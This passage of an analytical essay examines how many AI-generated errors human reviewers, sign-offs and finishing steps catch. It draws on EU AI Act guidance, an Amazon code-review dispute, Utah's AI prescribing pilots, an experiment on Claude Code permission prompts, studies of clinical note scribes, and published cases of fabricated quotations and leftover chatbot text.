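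If that developer had not tried it himself, the team might well have recorded one more failed deployment. But the specialists found the bug by installing the program where it had to run, and a script could have done that every day. The team agreed and added simple automated tests that start the program and try its basic functions. Humble and Farley tell the story to explain why teams need such tests, but the team wrote them only after a manual installation showed that a program could pass all its other tests and still not start.

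## The view that only a deliberate, recorded review counts

Companies almost never have the figures they need to work out whether a finisher catches more errors than she adds. Some people think this is reason enough not to call finishing work a check. They want the company to decide which errors it wants to stop, assign someone with the time and knowledge to catch them, and record the results.

The consulting firm BCG comes close to this position in its advice on generative AI, where it complains that companies "rely on human oversight without designing human oversight". BCG means employees who are told to review AI output but have no method, no time and no easy way to object. The complaint applies even more to a finisher, who isn't told to review anything.

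### No owner, no standard, no record

A check that nobody is responsible for can fail even when the warning appears on someone's screen, as happened at Knight Capital, where nobody had the job of reading the warning e-mails.

Without a standard, the check also depends on who does it. Suppose two production editors each lay out half of a company's reports, and each report reaches them with 30 errors. One knows the subject and corrects 18 errors per report in passing, while the other corrects 6. If the first editor leaves and the second takes over her reports, the errors left in each of those reports double from 12 to 24. A person still does the layout by hand, so the company's description of the process stays the same.

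Since neither editor kept a record, nobody will connect the extra errors with her departure, and the company may blame the AI system or the reviewer instead.

Finishers can catch errors reliably even when nobody records the corrections. An editor who corrects 60% of the errors in every report is preventing harm. The stronger argument for counting only deliberate, recorded reviews is that managers can't rely on a check without knowing its catch rate. They can't decide how much other checking to pay for, and they won't notice when the rate drops. The only good answer defenders of finishing work have is to start measuring the rate.

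### Where EU law draws the line

European law makes a similar distinction for published text. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act applies to anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or alter text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They must disclose that the text is artificial, unless it has been through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

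In guidelines published two weeks before that date, the European Commission (2026) defines human review as "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgment. The review must include checking the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can actually approve, change or reject the text because of its substance. Superficial or "solely formal" checks, such as spell-checking and grammatical correction, don't qualify. The Commission doesn't mention formatting, but adjusting margins and fonts is also solely formal.

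The Commission also rules out automated review, an editorial policy that exists only on paper, and quick approval by an editor who hasn't engaged with the text. In one of its examples, a site has to label articles that are written by AI, edited by a second AI system, and checked for grammar by a human editor before publication.

Under this rule, the proofreader's question about whether a county really had 410 sheriff's cruisers would therefore not count as a review. If she were the only person to read the story, the newspaper would still need the label, even though her question might prevent an embarrassing error. She noticed one odd number while looking for typos, and nobody checked the rest of the story's facts.

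Under the guidelines, the exemption no longer applies if an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off. A publisher can automate page layout after approval, but if AI then cuts the approved article to fit a phone screen, someone must review it again or the publisher must label it. The Commission lists AI summaries of articles written by people among the texts that need either a label or a review. So the law recognizes the check when reporters at an EU newspaper review such summaries, provided they check the substance.

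The law requires less record-keeping. In June, the European Commission (2026) published a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. Signatories outside the media must name whoever holds editorial responsibility and describe their review procedures and staff, but they do not have to document individual reviews. Media companies already subject to editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. The Commission reports that about 190 organizations had signed by the end of July.

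EU law therefore requires more than an incidental check but less than the fully measured review that BCG has in mind. The check must be deliberate and someone must be responsible for it, but nobody has to know what share of errors it catches. Two publishers can both qualify even if one's reviewers find most of the errors and the other's find hardly any.

The code is this lenient because it describes the label as a way to tell readers that a text is artificial, and expressly not as information about whether they can trust it. A publisher can skip human review entirely if it adds the label. Article 50(4) therefore supports the distinction between correcting spelling and reviewing a text, but it is weak evidence about which kind of checking stops more errors.

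### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Software companies have a stricter tool, the sign-off. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon was introducing one for code. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts that four severe incidents had hit Amazon's retail website in a single week. One lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. According to the Financial Times, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes.

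Amazon already reviewed code routinely. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* points out that the separate approval for work done with AI was new.

Amazon denies that the rule exists. The company told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need this sign-off, and said in its own statement that reports of new approval requirements are false. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* still treats the extra reviews as established and recommends that other companies require senior review for AI-assisted changes affecting revenue, legal compliance or customers.

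Amazon and the newspaper also disagree about the cause of the outages. A document prepared for an internal meeting originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed the phrase before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an out-of-date internal wiki.

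If Amazon's account is right, a senior engineer's approval could have prevented the incident only if that engineer knew something the tool and the junior engineer did not. The advice was wrong but plausible, and consistent with a page on the company's own wiki. A senior engineer who remembered that the system had changed might have stopped it, but one who checked the proposal against the same wiki would have approved it.

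Amazon mostly blames its systems, which it says let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. A limit on how far a faulty change can spread works even when every reviewer misses the fault, so it protects against more than a sign-off does. The two can be combined, and Treadwell seems to have wanted something similar. CNBC reported that he promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store. That would put reviewers where an error does the most damage, whereas the rule in the Financial Times report depends on an engineer's rank and tools, even though a senior engineer can also follow a bad wiki page.

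None of these accounts includes a count of faulty changes that senior engineers stopped. The Amazon case shows that people require sign-offs after a failure, but it can't show whether sign-offs work.

### Utah's planned withdrawal of review

Once an organization has named a check and made someone responsible for it, it can also remove the check gradually and watch what happens. Utah is doing this with AI systems that prescribe medicine. In October 2026, the state added three pilot programs, which cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

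The acne program uses an AI system from Nolla Health. It will run for one year and covers only treatments applied to the skin, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages in which physicians withdraw. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, they review a sample each week.

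The physicians do a different job at each stage. When they approve prescriptions in advance, they can stop a wrong one, but when they review it later, they can only correct it, perhaps after the patient has begun using the cream. The weekly sample mainly shows how often the AI is wrong, since nobody reviews the prescriptions outside it.

How much can physicians learn from 500 patients? Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, and the physicians recognize every mistake they see. The chance that they find at least one among n patients is

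1 − 0.999ⁿ

The physicians' chance of seeing at least one serious mistake is about 10% in the first 100 patients and 39% in the first 500, so they would probably reach the sampling stage without having seen one. If they recognize only half of the mistakes, their chance of noticing one in the first 500 drops to 22%. Common mistakes are much easier to find. If a mistake affects one patient in every hundred, physicians who are paying attention would almost certainly notice it among 500 patients.

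The plan is therefore good at revealing frequent errors but likely to miss rare ones. That limitation is reasonable to accept for acne creams, because a bad choice will seldom do grave harm, but much less so for a drug where one wrong dose can kill.

Utah's earlier program, run by the company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions and covers many more drugs. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an explainer by the law firm Dinsmore, says a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. About 10% of prescriptions then go into a random sample for safety review. Counting separately for each class makes sense because an AI that handles allergy pills well may handle blood pressure drugs less well. But the great majority of renewals will eventually reach the pharmacy without a physician looking at them, unless the AI detects a problem and refers the case to a clinician.

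The state's medical board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic program. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill and described such agreements as controlled tests. This was a fair defense of the program as it stood in April, but it has little bearing on the later stage, when most of that review is supposed to end. To justify the change, the state would need to know what the physicians had found and how many errors they had probably missed, as well as how many refills they had reviewed.

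Even so, Utah can ask for those numbers. A company that replaces its production editors with formatting software also removes a check, but usually all at once and without knowing that the check existed or that its results could have been counted.

### When approval becomes routine

A sign-off works only if the person approving has looked at what they are approving, and there is now good evidence that people often don't. The evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default used to ask its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. These prompts were clearly deliberate checks, because they existed to stop harmful actions and the agent could not proceed without an answer.

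Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts and attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off, and nearly half of the people using the command-line version had written standing rules that let Claude run almost any command without asking.

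Careful reviewers can have a high approval rate, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless. To find out what people were missing, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

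Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs and had little to lose. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which should have made them more careful than usual. Even if ordinary developers caught twice as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve about three in four.

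The experiment also suggests that a tired approver would add little as a second check behind software. Anthropic ran its automated check on the same commands, and it missed 116 of them. The testers caught 6 of those, about 5%. Even with their low overall catch rate, they would have caught about 16 if the two checks had been independent, so the testers tended to miss the same commands as the software.

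Permission prompts are an extreme case, since a developer may answer dozens or hundreds in a day in the middle of other work, while an editor may sign off five articles. But the drop from 17% to 5% is still a reason to worry about sending every AI-assisted change in a large company to a small group of senior engineers. Each approval is likely to become less reliable as they approve more changes.

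People behave differently when Claude shows them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of those plans. Anthropic takes this to mean that users look at plans more closely, but plans may also be wrong more often, and a person can reject a correct plan because she wants something else. Still, a plan gives her much more to compare with what she asked for than a single command in the middle of a long job does.

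Formal approval can mislead courts and customers as well as managers. BCG cites a 2023 case about credit applications before the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to BCG, the court found that decisions people appeared to be making were in effect automated, because those people routinely relied on a computed score.

### Telling a working sign-off from a nominal one

BCG gives reasons besides fatigue for why reviewers stop reviewing. After seeing many good outputs, they come to trust the system, which is how automation bias usually develops. They often get an answer without the evidence behind it, so they must either research it themselves or accept it because it seems about right. When the system does supply evidence, that evidence generally supports its answer. In BCG's example, software marks a permit application as complete because both supporting documents are there, without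 flagging that one may be unfinished.

Reviewers are also under time pressure. Companies buy AI to save time, and managers have savings targets, so a reviewer who spends an hour on something looks like the problem. Objecting may take more work than approving, because some reviewers have to build a case before anyone will believe the system is wrong.

A working sign-off reverses these conditions. The reviewer knows the subject well enough to recognize a plausible error. For example, BCG would have an experienced claims adjuster review insurance claims. She has a list of what to look for and can see the evidence for and against an answer. Her review time is already budgeted, and she can stop the work with a click. BCG also recommends spending more review on riskier decisions, which keeps the number of approvals down. This advice is sensible, but BCG supports it with experience from the consulting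 work it sells, not with measured catch rates.

A company can test its own reviewers in two ways. It can compare how often they reject something with how often the system is known to be wrong. BCG gives the example of a system that should be wrong 20% of the time, whose reviewers flag only 5% of its output. Even if every flag is correct, they are catching at most a quarter of the errors:

catch rate ≤ share rejected ÷ share containing errors = 5% ÷ 20% = 25%

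This requires a trustworthy estimate of the error rate, which the company can get by carefully testing the system before using it. The 97% figure for Claude Code can't provide that estimate, because nobody knows what share of ordinary commands are dangerous. The 3% that users rejected might include all of the dangerous ones or none.

The other method is to plant errors, as the vendor did in Anthropic's experiment. BCG suggests inserting a few mistakes and telling reviewers when they have missed one. It expects these reminders to keep people alert, but warns that too many will use up the time the AI was supposed to save. Planted errors measure the catch rate directly, but only for the kinds of errors someone thought to plant. For example, a reviewer who finds every misspelled name may still miss a correctly spelled name attached to the wrong person.

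Planting errors would also answer the complaint that nobody can rely on finishers. A publisher could put ten known errors into drafts before layout, see how many the production editor corrects, and remove the rest before publication. If she corrects four, the publisher has a first estimate of what it would lose by automating the layout. Before trusting that estimate, it would have to repeat the test over many drafts, using errors like those its AI system makes. It could also ask her to record each factual correction, which takes a few seconds.

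Turning her work into a formal sign-off is a bigger and riskier step. Colleagues earlier in the pipeline may check less carefully, knowing she has to approve the result. She may also start to treat the approval as a formality. If she has neither the sources nor the authority to change the text, signing will mostly make her the person the company can blame.

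## How many errors people catch when they finish machine-written notes

Hospitals are the best place to measure what finishers catch, because they often keep the machine's draft of a note, the edited text and the version the physician signed. If a recording of the physician's words also survives, researchers can count the errors in each version and see how many disappeared at each step, without relying on anyone to remember or report what they caught.

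### Dictated notes from 2016

The fullest count comes from speech recognition, an older kind of machine writing. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016 at two American health care organizations. The software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own transcript of each recording, replaying it at different speeds, and used it to find the errors in all three versions.

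Two practicing physicians then decided which errors were clinically significant, meaning the error could plausibly change how someone understood the note and so affect care, billing or a lawsuit. In one example, the software wrote verapamil, a heart drug, instead of Rapamune, a drug for transplant patients.

The counts below are from Zhou and colleagues, and the percentages follow from them.

| | Machine draft | After transcriptionist | After physician | Removed by transcriptionists | Removed by physicians, of what remained |
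|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 | 94% | 29% |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 | 91% | 49% |
| All errors, discharge summaries | 3,892 | 195 | 163 | 95% | 16% |
| All errors, operative notes | 1,756 | 138 | 112 | 92% | 19% |
| All errors, office notes | 2,513 | 128 | 53 | 95% | 59% |

Transcriptionists caught 7,700 of all 8,161 errors (94%), and physicians caught 133 of the remaining 461 (29%). Together they removed 96% of the errors, leaving 328. The signed notes had about 0.3 errors per 100 words, fewer than the 0.45 that the same researchers had earlier found in typed notes.

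The rates in the table are net of the errors people add while editing. One transcriptionist typed "hom" for "him", and the study's list of error types has a category for such slips. If physicians corrected 150 errors and introduced 17, the error count would fall by only 133. The true catch rates are therefore at least as high as those in the table.

The paper gives two figures for errors in office notes after transcription, 128 and 239. Only 128 is consistent with the overall total of 461. Physicians caught 59% of the errors in office notes if the figure is 128, or 78% if it is 239. Even 59% is far above their rate for the other notes, but all the office notes came from one of the two organizations, so the difference may come from how that organization's physicians worked.

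Physicians caught a larger share of clinically significant errors than of errors in general. That makes sense, since they have more reason to correct a wrong drug than a missing "the". But only 41 significant errors reached them, so the true catch rate for these errors could easily be as low as a third or as high as two thirds.

Some physicians evidently did very little checking. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a blank between question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes (7.4%) still contained these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. The marks are easy to spot, so the physicians who signed those notes either hadn't read them properly or no longer remembered the word. Forgetting is possible because half of all notes waited about a day or longer for a signature.

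Other errors were much harder to see. One physician dictated an order for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back.

### What the 94% does and doesn't measure

The transcriptionists' 94% catch rate comes from a designed check. They were paid to correct the text, and they had the recording and the time to check against it. A production editor who lays out a report usually has no source, time or instruction to check the text, so she shouldn't be expected to catch errors at a similar rate. The physicians' review was also a designed check, and the study didn't measure any incidental ones.

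Many of the errors were also easy to catch. In 2016 the software could turn "follow up in 3 to 5 days" into "neck veins are evaluated", and most of its errors involved ordinary English words rather than clinical information. Today's software makes fewer mistakes of this kind. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of speech and AI documentation tools, reports that an experimental system for dictated orthodontic records got only 3.7% of words wrong. A transcriptionist with a better draft would have fewer easy errors to remove, so her catch rate might fall even if she worked just as carefully.

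The researchers may also have missed some errors. When two of them separately marked the same 33 notes, each missed about 22% of the errors the other found. If they missed a larger share in the edited notes, where errors tend to be subtler, the transcriptionists' real catch rate was somewhat below 94%. The researchers also checked the notes against what the physician had said, so the catch rates don't measure how often anyone noticed that the physician had said the wrong thing.

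The 29% also doesn't measure how many errors physicians would catch without transcriptionists, because in this study they saw only the errors a professional had already missed. Working from the raw draft, they would see many obvious mistakes, and they might read more carefully if they knew nobody had corrected the text. But to deliver equally accurate notes, they would have to catch 96% of the errors by themselves. Zhou and colleagues doubted that physicians had the time, and warned that moving all the editing to them could lead to more errors.

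### Notes drafted from the conversation

Many physicians now do that editing alone. An ambient scribe is an AI system that records the conversation between physician and patient, transcribes it, and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a note. The draft goes to the physician without passing through a transcriptionist, much as computerized ordering removed the hospital clerks who copied out prescriptions. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) reports that one American health system used ambient scribes for more than 2.5 million visits in a year.

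Errors are harder to count in notes drafted from a conversation than in dictated notes. A dictated note should match what the physician said, but many different notes of the same conversation can be acceptable, because someone has to choose what to include and how to word it. If the signed note differs from the draft, the physician may have corrected a mistake, added something the draft didn't need, or just preferred another wording.

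This may be why reviewers still rely on the dictation study. O'Kane and colleagues write that human review makes a meaningful difference to AI-generated notes, and cite the study's 2016 figures, in which the share of notes with a clinically significant error fell from 63.6% to 7.8%. Transcriptionists accounted for most of that drop, bringing the share down to 14.7% before the physicians saw the notes. A physician who edits an ambient scribe's draft alone has no transcriptionist to correct it first.

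In 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, tried an ambient scribe for two months and rated 356 of their own drafts. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that 18% of these drafts left out something the physician would have included, 11.5% contained invented information, and 9.3% wrongly included or misattributed something from the conversation. About two thirds of the drafts had no problems, but 19 (5.3%) contained an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if left in. One of these drafts included an instruction for the patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not proposed.

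The total includes only the errors the physicians noticed, so we can't use it to calculate what share of all the errors they caught.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. The consultations were acted, recorded for research or written for the study. AI models, rather than the physicians who had seen the patients, searched the resulting 565 notes for errors, and two models from different companies then tried to refute each important one. At least one important error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. Two clinicians separately checked small samples of the surviving errors and upheld 32 of 33.

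The most useful finding for measuring catch rates is that the error count depended heavily on the instructions given to the model. The same model confirmed 9.3% of the proposed errors when told to be strict toward them and 79% when told to be lenient. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. If a hospital audited its drafts by the loosest standard and its signed notes by the strictest, review would seem to have fixed about 70% of the faulty notes even if nobody had changed anything. The dictation study avoided this problem by applying one standard to all three versions.

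Some errors are hard to miss when tidying a draft. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists using a scribe in Dutch report that it turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into "plantenzorg", which means plant care. They also found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft after a patient had talked about having cancer. That line looks normal in a medical note, so a person formatting it would need to know that the cardiologist had given no such advice to catch the error.

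In *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, Kuhn (2026) suggests that fluent drafts may discourage people from checking closely enough to find the errors. This fits Atlassian's finding that reviewers notice fewer flaws in polished text. He adds that omissions may be especially hard to find, because nothing on the page draws attention to what is missing.

### What clinicians change

Clinicians change the substance of the drafts. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, sorted 713 edits in 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. An edit could belong to more than one category. Of the edits, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or lab orders, 30.3% involved symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses. Changes to wording and style were much less common. Everyday and medical terms were swapped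 in 7.2% of edits, while 4.5% changed abbreviations, 4.1% made a statement more or less certain, and 3.1% changed the note's warmth or politeness.

This supports the idea that someone who works on a draft also attends to its content. It does not show how many errors they caught, because Guo and colleagues did not check whether the drafts were wrong or the edits were right. In one example, a clinician changed "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg", almost certainly correcting a mistake in the entry for this epilepsy drug. In another, "cramping" became "cramping at night", but the draft may have been true without the added words.

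They also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the 40.0% is a share of edits and doesn't measure how many notes clinicians left unchanged. None of their 11 categories covered rearranging or shortening a note, though they describe this as one of five common patterns and found many examples, including long paragraphs that clinicians turned into bullet lists. Ordinary finishing work was therefore more common than the low figures for wording and style suggest.

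The 30 clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* mentioned presentation more often than accuracy as a reason for editing. Twenty-six mentioned making the note look professional or easier to review, 25 mentioned adding detail their specialty needs, 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary requirements, and 17 mentioned correcting the record. A neurosurgeon explained that an insurer may refuse to approve an operation unless the note shows that the patient first spent enough weeks on other treatment, such as physical therapy. Adding that history is important to the patient, but the draft may have contained no false statement.

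Larger comparisons by the same research group also show that an edit alone is weak evidence of an error in the draft. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts and final versions of 62,811 note sections. Clinicians deleted 216,199 sentences, inserted 165,939 and reworded only 52,542. Some of the inserted sentences surely repaired omissions, which are the most common error in several audits of these drafts, but others added test results or plans that weren't available to the scribe. An automated comparison of the two versions can't separate the repairs from the additions.

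The same is true of words such as "likely" and "possible". Among sections where rewording changed how certain the text was, 3,440 became less certain and 2,516 became more certain. A clinician who adds "likely" may be correcting a scribe that stated her guess as fact, which several of those interviewed complained about. But one also described writing "low suspicion for lupus" as legal protection in case the diagnosis turned out differently.

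Much of the editing clinicians do is cutting. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that everyday terms fell by 28.1% between draft and final note, and medical terms by 29.1%. If clinicians had mostly been translating patients' language into medical language, the medical terms should have increased. Cutting can remove true symptoms as well as invented ones.

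All four studies come from one university, so their results may partly reflect local habits. Still, a hospital that counted every edit as a caught error would greatly overestimate how many errors its clinicians catch.

### Notes signed without a change

A scribe's error certainly survives if the physician signs the draft unchanged. In the Davis pilot, physicians did this with 143 of the 960 notes for which the vendor could supply editing data, or 14.9%. They changed 9% of the words in the typical note, but one physician changed an average of 1.9% and another 69.3%. Clinicians who never edit seem to be rare. At Irvine, Cho and colleagues found only 4 out of 207 whose final notes never differed from the drafts in their use of everyday terms.

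A careful physician will leave a good draft alone, so an unedited note may still have been read. The Davis figures also suggest that physicians did a lot of editing unrelated to errors. They found problems in about 32% of the drafts they rated but edited about 85% of notes. If the two samples are comparable, at least 53% of notes were edited despite having none of the problems the physicians were asked about.

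If unedited notes were as likely as the rest to contain a potentially serious error, about 0.8% of all notes (14.9% × 5.3%), or about 60 of the 7,545 in the pilot, would have gone into patients' records with such an error untouched. The real number of unedited notes with serious errors is probably lower, because physicians have the least reason to change the best drafts. But an edited note can also contain a serious error, if the physician shortened one paragraph and overlooked a wrong dose in the next, and nobody counted those errors. The physicians were also volunteers, who may have been more careful than average or more inclined to trust the software.

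### One direct test

Official guidance relies heavily on physicians catching these errors. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of guidance on AI scribes, finds that the documents agree most clearly on clinician verification, although they define it differently and automation bias makes it unreliable. Raka and colleagues argue that this safeguard works only if physicians are good at reviewing notes and actually review them, and that published research establishes neither. They propose training medical students on simulated notes with planted errors, which would also measure how many errors the students find.

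An experiment in Seoul comes closest to such a test. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, had six emergency physicians write discharge notes for 50 past cases, first without AI and then, after an hour's break, by editing AI drafts. The AI had worked from patients' records rather than conversations. The researchers found one fabrication in the 50 drafts, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced physician left it in.

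A catch rate of five in six is encouraging, but it is based on a single error. The physicians had also written their own notes on the same patient without AI shortly before, so, like the Bergen reporters, they already knew the right answer. The drafts also omitted something in six cases. The physicians' earlier notes left out the same items 58% of the time, so many of the omissions may not have mattered much, but the researchers don't report how often editing restored the missing items.

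Three other physicians then rated the notes without knowing who or what had written them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the edited notes scored 4.38 for correctness and the raw drafts 4.45. The edited notes also scored slightly lower for completeness but clearly higher for conciseness. The raters disagreed a good deal about correctness, and they saw each raw draft six times. When the researchers counted only the first rating of each case, the differences in correctness and completeness were no longer statistically significant, but the edited notes still scored higher for conciseness. The physicians who edited the notes had removed a serious invention almost every time, but the clearest effect of their editing was to shorten the notes.

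## Which errors survive editing and proofreading

Nobody knows what share of AI errors editors and proofreaders catch. Researchers have compared dictated hospital notes with their edited versions, but publishers rarely do the same with AI drafts and the edited and printed text. Most of the evidence comes from errors found after publication. These cases show which kinds of error get past professional editors, proofreaders and typesetters, but not how often.

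### Invented quotations in a book about truth

In May 2026, Steven Rosenbaum, who runs a media nonprofit, published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects what people believe. He had used ChatGPT and Claude while researching, writing and editing it. Five days after it came out, a New York Times reporter asked him for the source of one quotation. Two days later, the newspaper reported on its front page that the book contained quotations made up by AI.

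Rosenbaum (2026) says in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that his book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and that editors and proofreaders challenged his citations. Early on, AI searches gave him dead links, false article identification numbers, and quotations without a source, which he found easy to spot and remove. Yet 26 quotations in the finished book did not hold up. He says people caught the errors that "announced themselves" but missed some that "read cleanly".

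The Times exposed the false quotations by asking the people quoted. Its report, reprinted in the Miami Herald as *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, describes several kinds of error. The technology journalist Kara Swisher never said the words attributed to her. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations attributed to one of her books weren't in it and were also wrong. The quotation from Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, was real but came from a radio interview, not from the book cited as its source. A quotation from the researcher Lee McIntyre began with his own words and continued with words he had not used.

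The text looked fine in all four cases, and each error needed a different check. A proofreader could have caught the Barrett quotations by opening her book, or by knowing her work well enough to see that she would never have written them. Searching for Broussard's words might have made matters worse, because it would have confirmed that she said them. McIntyre told the Times that the ideas fitted his work and that one phrase looked "wonky", so even an expert on McIntyre might have missed the error.

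Rosenbaum has an interest in saying that the surviving errors were nearly impossible to see, because he is selling a revised edition and such errors are easier to forgive. When the Times first asked, he admitted to "a handful" of bad quotations. The Times's examples support his account of the surviving errors, but we have only his word that people caught the obvious ones, and he doesn't say how many there were. An obvious error did survive in his own article about the affair, which went out with the phrase "content-overload avanch".

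Some of the false quotations may also have entered the text after editing began. Rosenbaum writes that during 15 months of editing by people, the AI "fixed" some quotations that it could supposedly improve. He doesn't say after which round this happened, so some of the 26 may have gone through fewer than five rounds.

*Steven Rosenbaum* (Harbinger, 2026), the notes to a podcast interview, reports that about 20 fabricated quotations slipped past some 30 people who worked on the book. If each person had independently caught just 10% of the false quotations, only about 4% (0.9³⁰) would have survived. For 26 to reach print, the manuscript would have had to start with about 600, which is hardly possible in a book with a little over 400 citations. Either these people caught almost no errors of this kind, or they all tended to miss the same ones. Many of them were probably not looking for false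 quotations.

### Chatbot phrases in journal articles

Rosenbaum's rule has many exceptions, because obvious errors reach print too. Glynn (2024), in *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, analyzed 500 journal articles and conference papers that seemed to contain chatbot text. Of these, 49% referred to the date when the chatbot's training data ended. Nearly a third contained "certainly, here", a phrase that used to open chatbot answers. Another 58 papers contained "regenerate response", the label of a button in early versions of ChatGPT, which authors had copied along with the answer. The introduction to an article about lithium batteries began, "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic".

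A reader can see that this sentence doesn't belong without knowing anything about batteries. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who had found the phrase "As an AI language model, I" in nine papers, told Retraction Watch (2023) that he was not in the business of these journals and still saw the red flag.

But the 500 papers are weaker evidence about copy editors than they seem. Glynn found most of them by searching for typical phrases, and those searches could not find papers from which an editor had removed the phrases. Major publishers produced only about a fifth of the papers, while 62 came from journals that had no confirmed registration number or used another journal's. Some of these journals may not employ anyone to read an article before posting it.

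The reference list of one article in the journal PLOS ONE contained the words "regenerate response". After someone noticed them, a check of the whole list found that 18 of the 76 references apparently didn't exist. Glynn writes that these references had gone unnoticed through peer review, copyediting and typesetting. The stray words had passed through the same steps. They did no harm to the science, but without them the invented references might never have been found.

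Finishing work can hide errors as well as fix them, which complicates the view that it is a safeguard. Glynn points out that light proofreading is enough to remove a chatbot's phrases but not necessarily the invented facts that came with them. A typesetter who had quietly deleted "regenerate response" would have removed the clue to 18 other errors.

Some of these phrases got in during finishing. In one published correction, the authors explained that they had used ChatGPT to improve the English of newly added passages and, in their haste, had left in the button label. Since the passages were new, the first reviewers may not have seen them.

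A phrase sometimes stays in an article even after someone has seen it. One journal issued a correction for an article that contained the words "As of my last knowledge update in September 2023", but didn't remove them. Journals had corrected only 3% of Glynn's 500 examples by the time of the analysis.

### Newspapers and magazines

On 12 November 2025, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn printed a story about car sales that ended with a chatbot's offer to write "an even snappier 'front-page style' version". Readers noticed the extra paragraph in print (Mothership, 2025). Dawn's *Regret* (2025), a note published the next day, says the report had been "edited using AI", against the newspaper's policy. A printed story has to go through layout after editing, but the note doesn't say whether a person did the layout or read the finished page.

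*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of such incidents in the trade magazine Press Gazette. In July 2026, Marie Claire Australia published an article about a film that contained the words "this version feels a little tighter and more magazine-style". The publisher said that the reporter had used AI to refine the wording, which its rules allow, and that its own journalists edit and publish everything on the site. In May, a Telegraph article about Donald Trump's trip to China included a paragraph introducing "two additional subheads". The Telegraph declined to comment, so the steps that article went through are unknown.

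The leftovers in Dawn and Marie Claire came from editing or rewording existing text, and the one in the Telegraph seems to have as well. In these cases, the finishing step introduced the errors, and few later checks remained to catch them.

A better-known case involves plausible errors. In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer carried a summer supplement that recommended books that don't exist. A freelancer had used AI to produce the list for King Features, a company that sells ready-made content to newspapers. The section was 56 pages long, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The Sun-Times said its editors did not review the section before publication. The case therefore shows that a newspaper can insert 56 pages without anyone on its staff having to read them, not that editors read the list and missed the invented titles.

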